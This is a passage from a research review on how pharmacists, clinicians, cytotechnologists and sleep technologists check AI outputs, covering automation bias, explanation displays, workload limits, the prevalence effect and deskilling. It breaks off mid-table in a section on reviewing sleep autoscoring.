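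The researchers also tracked the pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, found that pharmacists spent a median of only 0.27 seconds reading the histogram. But those who had it looked at the pills for longer, 0.92 seconds compared with 0.80 in the checkbox group. Across both groups, the median time on the filled bottle rose from 0.81 seconds when the advice was correct to 1.30 when it was wrong, so the pharmacists apparently noticed that something didn't fit.

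Both papers describe the same experiment but recommend different displays. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because it led pharmacists to catch more misfills. Tsai and colleagues prefer the plain checkboxes because the histogram may overload people doing a fairly simple task. Since inspecting the pills is the job of a pharmacist who must check every prescription, spending longer on them is not obviously a drawback.

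### Drafts that a clinician must approve

In some health-record systems, a language model drafts replies to patients' messages, and a clinician has to approve each draft before it is sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

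Frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking. A doctor may shorten a draft and make it warmer while leaving a wrong dose in place. These studies often use measures such as the number of changed characters, which don't separate edits to style from corrections of errors. To measure the error detection rate, researchers have to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remain when the drafts are sent.

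Human checking removes many errors from clinical notes. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. Explanations attached to the sentences in a draft are little help with this, since a missing sentence has no explanation. A technologist has the same difficulty finding an arousal that autoscoring failed to mark.

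### Heat maps that gave a biased model away

If an explanation can ever expose an error, it should do so when a model relies on something plainly irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with vignettes, short case descriptions that stand in for real patients. Each vignette described a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and the clinician had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination of them.

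In an experiment reported by The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations, which were heat maps on the chest X-ray, and 231 saw the predictions without explanations. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and by 4.4 points when they also saw explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations reduced this loss by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

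The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw bone highlighted could have concluded that the model was not using signs of pneumonia at all. But the clinician would have to treat the heat map as evidence about the model while trying to diagnose a patient. They may also assume that a computer can find signs of disease where people wouldn't look. The Korean sleep researchers had likewise expected faulty explanations to reveal wrong labels, but found no improvement.

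### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Another option, called selective prediction, is to hide the doubtful predictions. Unlike in selective review, the clinician still decides every case, but gets no suggestion for some of them. Many evaluations of selective prediction are simulations that assume people who are told the AI has abstained will decide as they would without it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model's prediction for at least one disease was likely to do harm. One group saw all the predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm.

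On the diagnoses where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, while those who saw the wrong predictions did so 50% of the time. Withholding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more diseases that needed treatment than they had without AI. The increase was larger among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before. Clinicians had confirmed in advance that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the disease, yet some may still have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

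These results come from a favourable version of selective prediction. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Real software has to use its own confidence estimates to decide what to hide, so it will show some wrong predictions. The comparison with unaided work is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups, because everyone did the unaided cases first.

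If a sleep laboratory hid the software's doubtful suggestions, technologists would notice a missing sleep stage label because they would have to enter one. But hiding a suggested arousal or breathing event would leave a blank stretch of recording that looks the same as one where the software found nothing. If technologists react as these clinicians did, they will miss more of these events, so the software would need to mark where it abstained.

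### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the explanations were meant to be local and put boxes around the suspicious areas. The others compared the X-ray with a typical image of the proposed disease, which the experimenters called a global explanation, although it also explains one particular output.

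When the advice was right, physicians gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases if they saw boxes and 85.3% if they saw example images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% of cases with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds compared with 23.

The boxes seem to have made physicians align their diagnosis with the advice faster, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The experimenters describe this quick alignment as reliance without verification. Ratings of usefulness did not differ clearly between the two kinds of explanation, so the physicians may not have noticed the boxes' effect on their behaviour.

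The low accuracy with wrong advice is alarming, but the experiment doesn't show how much the wrong advice lowered it, because nobody read the X-rays without AI and some were hard. Even with correct advice, only about half of the physicians found a rib fracture in one of them. All the advice also came with an explanation, so the experiment can rank the two displays but can't show that either was better than no explanation.

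Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without marks on the image. Marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal medicine and emergency physicians and by 3.4 among radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, and the authors conclude that non-specialists benefit more. The data give limited support for that conclusion, because the two gains may not differ from each other. In the Korean sleep study, the less experienced technicians also gained more.

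The experiment's bigger limitation for mandatory review is that all the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted everything without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the same limitation in its own experiment. Neither experiment can show whether explanations help people catch errors.

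Other recent work suggests that explanations add little benefit over a bare prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

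The accuracy of an explanation also matters, but accurate explanations don't always help. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that a largely inaccurate explanation lowers people's performance when the AI is right, and that a correct explanation misleads people into agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. A similar case in sleep staging is an explanation that points to a real spindle in an epoch that should be scored N3.

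Displays also differ in which errors they reveal. In the interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of software that stages cancer from scans, one display let radiologists verify individual lesions and find local errors, but it did not show how the software had combined the lesions into a stage. The display the radiologists trusted most followed clinical reasoning but required more mental effort.

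### The experiments compared

Each row compares people who saw the explanation with people who saw the alternative named in the third column. A dash means the comparison has no time figure.

| Study and task | Sample | Explanation and alternative | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues, filled bottles | 30 pharmacists | Confidence histogram or checkboxes alone | Misfills caught: 96.1% or 91.8%; correct bottles accepted: 94.1% or 99.2% | Misfills caught: 83.3% or 76.7%; correct bottles accepted: 86.2% or 81.2% | 0.3–1.9 s faster |
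| Jabbour and colleagues (2023), respiratory failure | 457 clinicians | Heat map or none | Standard model: 1.5 points higher | Biased model: 2.3 points higher, not significant | – |
| ChestAId, chest X-rays | 220 physicians | Boxes or example images | 92.8% or 85.3% | 23.6% or 26.1%, no clear difference | About 4 s faster |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 222 physicians | Marks on the image or none | 5.7 points higher for non-radiologists; 3.4 for radiologists, not significant | No wrong advice | – |
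| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency map or none | 88.5% or 87.7% over all scans, not significant | Included in the overall figure | – |

Only the pharmacy experiment gives much evidence that a display helped reviewers reject wrong outputs, and that display showed the model's confidence rather than why it chose an answer. The standard model in the 2023 vignette trial also made some mistakes, so its row is approximate.

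### Why the average can rise while errors get through

An average hides errors because right outputs usually outnumber wrong ones. If p is the share of advice that is right, then

change in average accuracy = p × change when the AI is right + (1 − p) × change when it is wrong

In the ChestAId experiment, p was 0.75. Going from example images to boxes changed accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and −2.5 when it was wrong:

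0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × (−2.5) = 5.0

The boxes therefore look like a clear improvement, even though physicians with the boxes rejected slightly fewer wrong diagnoses. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the two changes stayed the same, the average would rise by 7 points. The average depends less on whether people catch the AI's mistakes when the AI makes fewer of them.

An explanation can raise average accuracy without containing any useful information. Suppose it persuades people to accept an extra 4% of the advice, right or wrong, and that in those cases their own answer would have been wrong when the AI was right and right when it was wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they gain 3 percentage points from the right advice and lose 1 from the wrong advice. Average accuracy rises by 2 points, but they catch fewer of the AI's errors. Anything that encourages agreement will have this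 effect as long as the AI is right more than half of the time.

An average can also combine a gain on one kind of case with a loss on another. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) asked 20 physicians to predict whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer, first alone and then with a model and feature attributions. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Sensitivity, the share of controlled cancers they predicted correctly, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but they became slightly worse at identifying patients whose cancer would not be controlled. This pattern would appear if the physicians had become more willing to answer "yes". The published averages don't show what they did when the model was wrong.

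For mandatory review, an experiment should report results for right and wrong AI outputs separately and include enough wrong ones to measure how reviewers handle them. The pharmacy trial reported them separately, but each pharmacist saw only two misfilled bottles that the AI had approved.

### Making the reviewer judge first

If reviewers agree too readily with the AI, software can require them to commit to an answer before it shows the AI's answer. The quality-control pass in sleep scoring is based on this idea. Without such a rule, reviewers may consult the AI very early. In about 42% of the pharmacy trials with AI, the pharmacist looked at the checkboxes before looking at either picture of the pills.

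The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians are more accurate when they judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. Judging first protects them from the AI's errors, but it can also make them defend their own. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, summarise two experiments with opposite results. Yin and colleagues found that physicians engaged more deeply with advice, and were more accurate, when it came after their own diagnosis. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, and that those who had already given a diagnosis rarely changed it.

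The ChestAId experiment suggests that looking at an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. The physicians had to open the X-ray first, and most still gave a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. They had not written down a diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately.

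Kim and colleagues tested a version of the AI that interrupts only when it disagrees with the pharmacist. Fifty pharmacists accepted or rejected each bottle, and if the AI disagreed, it prompted them to confirm or change their answer. In another block of trials, they saw the AI's advice from the start. The study measured trust rather than accuracy, using a scale from 0 to 100 after every bottle. When the AI rejected a correct bottle, trust fell by about 2 points more if it had interrupted the pharmacist than if its advice had been visible from the start.

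This loss may reflect how often the experimental AI was wrong. The experiment's trials included 60 correct bottles that the AI recognised, 16 correct bottles that it didn't, and 19 misfills that it recognised. If the pharmacists had made errors at the unaided rates from Lester and colleagues' trial, the AI would have challenged about 7 wrong decisions and at least 15 right ones per hundred. At its normal accuracy, the model would make at most about 15 mistaken challenges per thousand bottles. Pharmacists would probably mind these rarer challenges less, although each one would still interrupt their work.

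How much time it takes to make a first judgement before seeing the software's output depends on the task. A pharmacist can judge a bottle in a few seconds and has to inspect the pills anyway. A technologist who scores a whole night before seeing the software's labels saves no time. A laboratory could instead hide the labels for selected epochs, but it would have to choose them in a way that doesn't reveal where the software has low confidence. Otherwise, the technologist might react to a missing label as the clinicians did in selective prediction.

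An AI tool can also show evidence without an answer. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people received an AI recommendation and explanation before deciding, the same two after deciding, or only the explanation before deciding. All three approaches improved decisions, but only the third also helped people learn. This gives some support to the displays Fok and Weld mention, which present evidence and leave the choice to the person.

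### What a simulation leaves out

None of these experiments took place during a working shift. The pharmacists spent about an hour in a quiet room checking photographs, and knew that researchers were recording them. At work, most pharmacists inspect a physical bottle. As Tsai and colleagues point out, they may also have to check for drug interactions, confirm the number of pills and correct the instructions to the patient at the same time. Pharmacists at a busy counter may not look at a display that took a quarter of a second to read in the experiment.

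Clinicians reading a vignette can't examine the patient or notice signs of distress that the description leaves out. Participants may also hurry. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) suspect that some rushed through the questionnaire, although understanding the model took time.

In Kim and colleagues' study, pharmacists learned after every AI-assisted bottle whether they and the AI had been right. In a working pharmacy, a mistake may come to light weeks later or never, so pharmacists can't learn as quickly when to distrust the software. A real mistake can also harm someone and expose the pharmacist to legal action, which gives pharmacists a stronger reason to check than an experiment does.

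The frequency of errors is probably the most important difference. In Lester and colleagues' trial, nearly a quarter of the bottles were misfilled, and about one bottle in every five or six came with bad advice. Reviewers who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert, so the trial may overstate how many they would catch at work. Researchers have a practical reason to inflate the rate. At 15 misfills per thousand bottles, each group would have needed to check 24,000 bottles to see 360 misfills, and an average US community pharmacy takes about 20 weeks to fill that many prescriptions.

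## How time pressure and workload affect checking in routine practice

In routine practice, a reviewer works through a queue of cases with no researcher watching. Cervical cytology provides the best evidence on how this affects checking, because US law limits how many slides one person may examine in a day. The work also resembles the review of autoscoring, because software selects what to look at, a trained person decides, and most of what that person sees is normal.

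### The daily limit on slides

A cytotechnologist screens Pap tests, which are slides of cells from the cervix, for changes that can lead to cancer. Under a federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even if they work at two laboratories. The full 100 must take at least eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. The rule, which Roberson (2012) quotes in a comment to a federal advisory committee, prohibits laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. New York's public health laboratory lists a stricter maximum of 80 gynecologic slides in its proposed revisions (Wadsworth Center, 2026).

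Imaging systems made the slides harder to count. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide and picks 22 fields of view based on the size and staining of the cell nuclei. The cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative if none of the fields looks abnormal, but has to examine the whole slide if any does (Faison, 2012). A rival system, FocalPoint, shows 10 fields.

When FDA approved these systems, it allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Laboratories found the labelling hard to interpret and counted slides in different ways, and some supervisors never set personal limits. The agency that runs Medicare, which also oversees clinical laboratories, reported the problem to FDA. In 2010 the two agencies settled on a formula, which Gagnon (2012) gives in full:

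0.5 × (slides seen in fields only) + 1.5 × (slides seen in fields and then in full) + 1 × (slides seen only in full) ≤ 100

In one of FDA's examples, a cytotechnologist examines 35 slides by hand, views only the fields on 60, and views both the fields and the whole slide on another 20. These 115 slides count as 95, because a fields-only review counts as half a slide and a review of both counts as one and a half. FDA (2016) equates a full review with 4.8 minutes and a fields-only review with 2.4 minutes. These times are an eight-hour day divided by 100 and by 200, with no time for breaks.

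The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh (2012) has criticised this arithmetic, pointing out that the workload studies, including the trials for the FDA, counted every imaged slide as one slide. Counting each as half a slide allows a person to view 200 a day if none needs a full review.

The evidence behind the original limit of 200 was also weak. The manufacturer's trial reported average rates of up to 230 slides a day, but the person with that average had screened only about 129 slides a day, in 4.5 hours, and the company had scaled the figure up to eight hours. It calculated the highest daily rate, 320, by scaling up one person's best hour.

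### From 87 slides a day to 118

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three cytotechnologists in Indianapolis who screened 9,667 Pap tests with ThinPrep over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, and aimed for a target about 15% higher in the last two. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

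| | Usual speed | Target speed |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that got a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Misses found on rescreening | 11 | 21 |
| Misses relative to abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

Under FDA's formula, the faster pace counts as only about 83 slides a day, so it was comfortably legal.

The statistics are weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Elsheikh and colleagues report that abnormal findings fell from 10.4% of slides to 8.3% at the faster pace, with a P value below .001. But the three cytotechnologists' individual counts add up to 8.6% at that pace, which gives a P value of about .02. Another table lists 300 abnormal findings among 3,107 slides, or 9.7%, and a fall that small could easily be due to chance. The P value for the rise in misses was .08. It dropped below .01 only after the researchers tripled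 the number of misses, because they assumed that rescreening finds only about 30% of them. Multiplying the counts adds no evidence. The fast weeks also always came last, and the cytotechnologists knew that colleagues would recheck their work.

The interviews are more informative about how people save time. All three interviewees set themselves a quota, though nobody had imposed one, and two worked with a timer. They stopped glancing at the area around the 22 fields, a check the laboratory encouraged but the system did not require. They treated slight changes in the cells as normal, where previously they would have done a full review, and they stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They said they could not keep up this pace routinely.

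The extra misses on rescreening are more worrying than the findings that disappeared, some of which may have mattered little. Among the slides reported as having atypical cells, the share that tested positive for high-risk human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. The cytotechnologists had apparently stopped reporting some of the more doubtful slides, much as a hurried sleep technologist might leave an equivocal epoch alone.

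Elsheikh later wrote that a similar study of three people who used FocalPoint had similar results. When cytotechnologists missed an abnormality, the software had usually shown them at least one field where it was visible, and they had looked at that field and moved on.

Pooled data from several studies suggest that accuracy begins to fall at about 30 slides a day for some kinds of manual screening, and at about 70 with ThinPrep if a tenth of the slides are abnormal. A professional task force has called the legal limit extremely high. In CAP Today, Elsheikh concluded that faster work cancels out the accuracy that imaging adds. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* notes that how much imaging helps depends on how fast people worked without it. Imaging compared less well with manual screening when researchers included only manual screeners who read at most 50 slides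 a day and spent at least six minutes on each.

### Newer systems shorten the look again

In 2024 FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which replaces the fields of view with a gallery of individual cells. A neural network searches a digital image of the slide, which can hold 100,000 cells. It shows the reviewer 30 cells or clusters in five rows, grouped by the diagnosis they suggest, and the reviewer can open 30 more. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, users must look at the entire gallery before giving a result, and should examine the glass slide if they are unsure. Each case counts as half a slide, so one person may review 200 cases a day.

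In the company's trial, teams at four laboratories found 81.5% of high-grade lesions (serious precancerous changes) or cancers with Genius and 74.0% by manual review. They also raised more false alarms with Genius. At one laboratory, the share found rose from 54.4% to 83.8%, but at another it fell from 87.4% to 77.5%. The system seems to have helped most where manual screening had been poor. All the teams did the manual review first and the Genius review last, at least four weeks later, so practice could account for part of the change.

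The 12 cytologists' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. FDA found almost no relation between a cytologist's median time and the share of abnormal cases they detected, and concluded that the data did not indicate an effect of review time on accuracy. But this comparison is between different people. A fast cytologist may be more skilled, and the comparison can't show what would happen if that person had to work even faster. The Indianapolis study, by contrast, changed how fast the same people worked.

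Between 31% and 39% of the trial's cases were abnormal, compared with about 10% in Indianapolis, so reviewers had reason to stay alert. In a separate comparison published in 2025, review took 70 seconds per case with Genius and 138 with ThinPrep, and agreement with the original diagnosis was similar. Much of this time saving could be real, because the reviewer no longer has to move a slide under a microscope.

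### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. This is called the prevalence effect, and it affects experts too. In an experiment in Boston and South Wales, cytologists judged pictures of cells. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal pictures when half of all the pictures were abnormal, and 30% when only 2% or 5% were. In South Wales, where the pictures were different, the share missed rose from 27% to 42%.

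Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working breast-screening service miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to the normal workflow, half of them with cancer, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half were positive. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Part of the difference may come from the setting, since people may read more carefully in a study.

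*How one block of trials influences the next* attributes the effect to at least two causes. People demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, and they stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a third possible cause, a motor habit in which someone who has responded "nothing here" many times may do so again before they have finished looking. A technologist who presses the key for the next epoch hundreds of times a night could easily form this habit.

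A second opinion doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), researchers combined different people's labels for images. When only 10% of the images contained the target, individuals in one study missed more than half of the targets, and the combined labels missed even more. Voting increases errors when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

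Wrong sleep labels are more common than cancers in screening, so the effect may be smaller in a sleep laboratory. But many of these labels are debatable, and errors that any competent scorer would correct are rarer. The sleep experiments described earlier did not vary how often the software was wrong, so they can't show how large the effect is for technologists.

Long sessions are a separate problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research on pilots and other people who monitor machines, and reports that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours. People get worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they do the task. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments disappeared quickly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the examiner moves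 on. The technologist can always look at an epoch again, but may not want to at the end of a third recording.

Fatigue from longer sessions probably does not explain the misses in Indianapolis. At the faster pace, the cytotechnologists screened for 6.7 hours a day instead of 7.3 because they ran out of slides.

### When the software gets better

Software that makes fewer errors also makes errors rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a technologist reviews 960 epochs with three versions of a program:

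| Software's error rate | Wrong labels | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 144 | 70% | 101 | 43 |
| 13.5% | 130 | 65% | 85 | 45 |
| 5% | 48 | 50% | 24 | 24 |

These detection rates are invented. The small upgrade leaves the patient slightly worse off because a modest decline in checking outweighs the gain in accuracy. The large upgrade helps even though the technologist misses half the errors. Detection would have to fall to about 10% before the most accurate program left as many errors as the least accurate one.

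Review becomes much less productive, though, as the program becomes more accurate. If review takes 80 minutes either way, the technologist corrects an error every 48 seconds with the least accurate program and every 200 seconds with the most accurate. Wrongly changing correct labels also offsets a larger share of the corrections. If the technologist wrongly changes 2% of correct labels, this adds about 18 errors to the most accurate program's scoring, which cancels most of the 24 corrections. That percentage may fall too, because people usually raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

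Research on automation gives some support to this pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes from research on diagnostic aids that people rely more on better automation, but still less than its accuracy warrants. The same technologist may therefore overlook wrong labels in a long run of good ones and still overrule the software when it is right.

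### What records from working clinics show

Health-record systems log how long clinicians spend on AI-drafted replies to patients and how many drafts they use. In a pilot at Stanford, clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and spent no less time on their messages. At UC San Diego, physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% more time reading, wrote replies that were about 18% longer, and spent as long as before writing them. In these clinics, checking the drafts seems to have used up whatever time they saved.

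Logs like these don't show whether anyone caught the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. They caught omissions about as often as incorrect information, which is evidence that omissions aren't especially hard for people to find. But one experiment with simulated messages can't establish whether the same is true of clinical notes or sleep recordings.

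Time records are also ambiguous. A short review may mean that the draft was good, that the reviewer was skilled or that nobody read it carefully. A long one may include a phone call. If slow reviewers make more mistakes, it may be because their manager gives them the hardest cases. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses a more direct measure of effort. In its test, an AI model checked financial summaries drafted by another AI. The model could look up the original figures one line at a time, and the researchers counted the lookups. The result is not direct evidence about people, but a sleep laboratory could similarly log whether a technologist enlarged a channel or went back to an earlier page.

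### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who always starts from the software's answer may gradually get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the video. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their four Polish centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

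The study has no control group of centres without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the skill but got into the habit of looking less carefully, which would probably be easier to reverse.

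Loss of skill differs from automation bias, which affects people while they can see the machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience gave some protection, but today's experienced readers learned to read without AI.

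The same problem could affect a sleep laboratory. A technologist who has scored thousands of nights by hand knows what N1 looks like without the software's label, but someone who has only corrected machine scoring may never develop their own standard. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* considers young pathologists the most vulnerable to over-reliance. It suggests showing them confidence measures, but notes that only a long-term study could show how these measures affect training.

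### Explanations when there are only seconds

The Indianapolis cytotechnologists kept the required steps and dropped the optional ones. An explanation that a reviewer has to open is an optional step. In advising against a menu, the Korean sleep technicians predicted that reviewers would skip such steps, and reviewers would also skip a 130-word rationale for every epoch. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information when its expected value outweighs the effort of getting it. Opening a panel seems like more effort at the end of a shift, and its expected value seems lower after a hundred correct labels.

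Reviewers under time pressure are most likely to keep using marks on the signal itself, because they see them while doing the required task. The fields of view and the Genius gallery, for example, show the reviewer the cells the software selected as important, though not its reasons for selecting them. But in cytology, hurried reviewers stopped looking outside the marked fields and still overlooked abnormal cells inside them. Highlights on a sleep recording carry the same risks.

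A reviewer who is short of time can also use a confidence score or a brief warning, since the pharmacists needed only a quarter of a second to read their histogram. Even a short message can change what people do. *The message matters* reports that changes to a yes-or-no recommendation from cancer-detection software affected how well people found rare cancers. But if a warning appears on a fifth of all epochs and most of the flagged labels are right, the technologist will learn that it rarely leads to a correction, and the prevalence effect may then apply to the flagged epochs too.

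Written reasons and comparisons with similar cases take longer, so they suit a dispute about one epoch or a teaching session better than a whole night's review. Routine work may still warrant some explanation, because *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to become complacent with reliable automation when they get no explanation of its behaviour. A short briefing on the software's usual mistakes could provide that explanation without adding anything to the screen.

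### Who sets the pace in a sleep laboratory

No federal rule limits how many sleep recordings a technologist may review in a day. The pace depends on staffing, how the laboratory earns money and how much time managers expect the software to save. Insurers generally pay the same for a sleep study whether the scoring took 30 minutes or two hours, so time spent checking adds to the laboratory's costs but not its revenue.

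When reviewers are paid per recording, checking carefully can lower their hourly pay. Suppose a scoring company pays $60 for a night's recording that takes two hours to score by hand, or $30 an hour, and halves the fee when it introduces autoscoring. A careful technologist who takes 80 minutes to review the recording now earns $22.50 an hour, while one who takes 40 minutes earns $45.

Technologists on a fixed salary still face time pressure if their schedule assumes the time saving a vendor promised. A technologist who takes two hours to score a recording can finish four in an eight-hour shift. If a vendor claims that review takes 40 minutes, a manager might schedule 12. If careful review really takes 80 minutes, the technologist has time for only six and must either fall behind or spend half as long on each. Recordings from patients with severe sleep apnea add to the pressure because they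 contain far more events to check than average.

Laboratories should treat vendors' figures as unverified until they know how the vendor measured them. The early ThinPrep rates came from scaling up a few good hours, and a sleep vendor could do the same with a few clean recordings. A useful figure would cover whole nights from ordinary patients, include arousals and breathing events as well as sleep stages, and come with a count of the errors that remained after review. Without that count, the scorer who finished in five minutes by checking only the flagged events would appear to have done best.

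A laboratory can time its own reviews, but its routine logs will have the same gaps as those from other clinics. If reviews get shorter after a software update, the labels may have improved or the technologists may have started to trust them more. If the laboratory also hired fewer people that month, it can't use the log to separate the effect of the software from that of staffing. It would learn more by having the same technologists review comparable recordings at two paces, in random order, and having someone who doesn't know the pace rescore a sample of the epochs from scratch.

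## Comparing ways to organise the review

A laboratory with too few hours for careful checking can still choose what its technologists check. They can check the whole recording, check only the parts the software marks as doubtful, or leave the physician to check the software's scoring. An explanation serves a different purpose in each case.

### Where a full review improves the scoring

Early validation studies make it hard to tell what the reviewer added. In 2015, Punjabi and colleagues tested Philips's Somnolyzer on 97 recordings against technologists from four laboratories. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software's apnea–hypopnea index correlated at 0.93 with the technologists' after an expert had reviewed its scoring. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* describes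 the same correlation as one between manual and automatic scoring. If Choo and colleagues are right, the figure combines the software's accuracy with any corrections the reviewer made.

Choo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the scoring before and after the review. They ran a commercial program, Neurobit PSG, on recordings of 86 patients at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. One of five hospital technologists had scored each recording by hand, and a technologist at an American company had scored them all independently. At least six months later, the hospital's technologists thoroughly reviewed the software's scoring of the same recordings. Some of the researchers worked for Neurobit.

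The reviewers changed 10,160 stage labels, about 118 per night. Agreement with the hospital's earlier scoring rose from 79.6% to 82.2%, but agreement with the outside technologist fell from 79.6% to 78.4%. On epochs where the two manual scorings agreed, the software's labels matched them 89.4% of the time before the review and 89.8% after it, a net gain of three or four labels per patient. Nearly half of the changes moved epochs from N2 to N1, from wakefulness to N1 or from N2 to N3, distinctions on which people often disagree. Choo and colleagues conclude that reviewing the stages mainly added the hospital's own bias.

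The review did improve two measures that can depend on a single epoch. The intraclass correlation with the average of the two manual scorings rose from 0.91 to 0.97 for time to fall asleep, and from 0.86 to 0.96 for time to first REM sleep.

The results for events look much better. The table gives intraclass correlations for the number of events per patient.

| | Software and hospital | Software and outside technologist | Software and their average | Reviewed scoring and their average |
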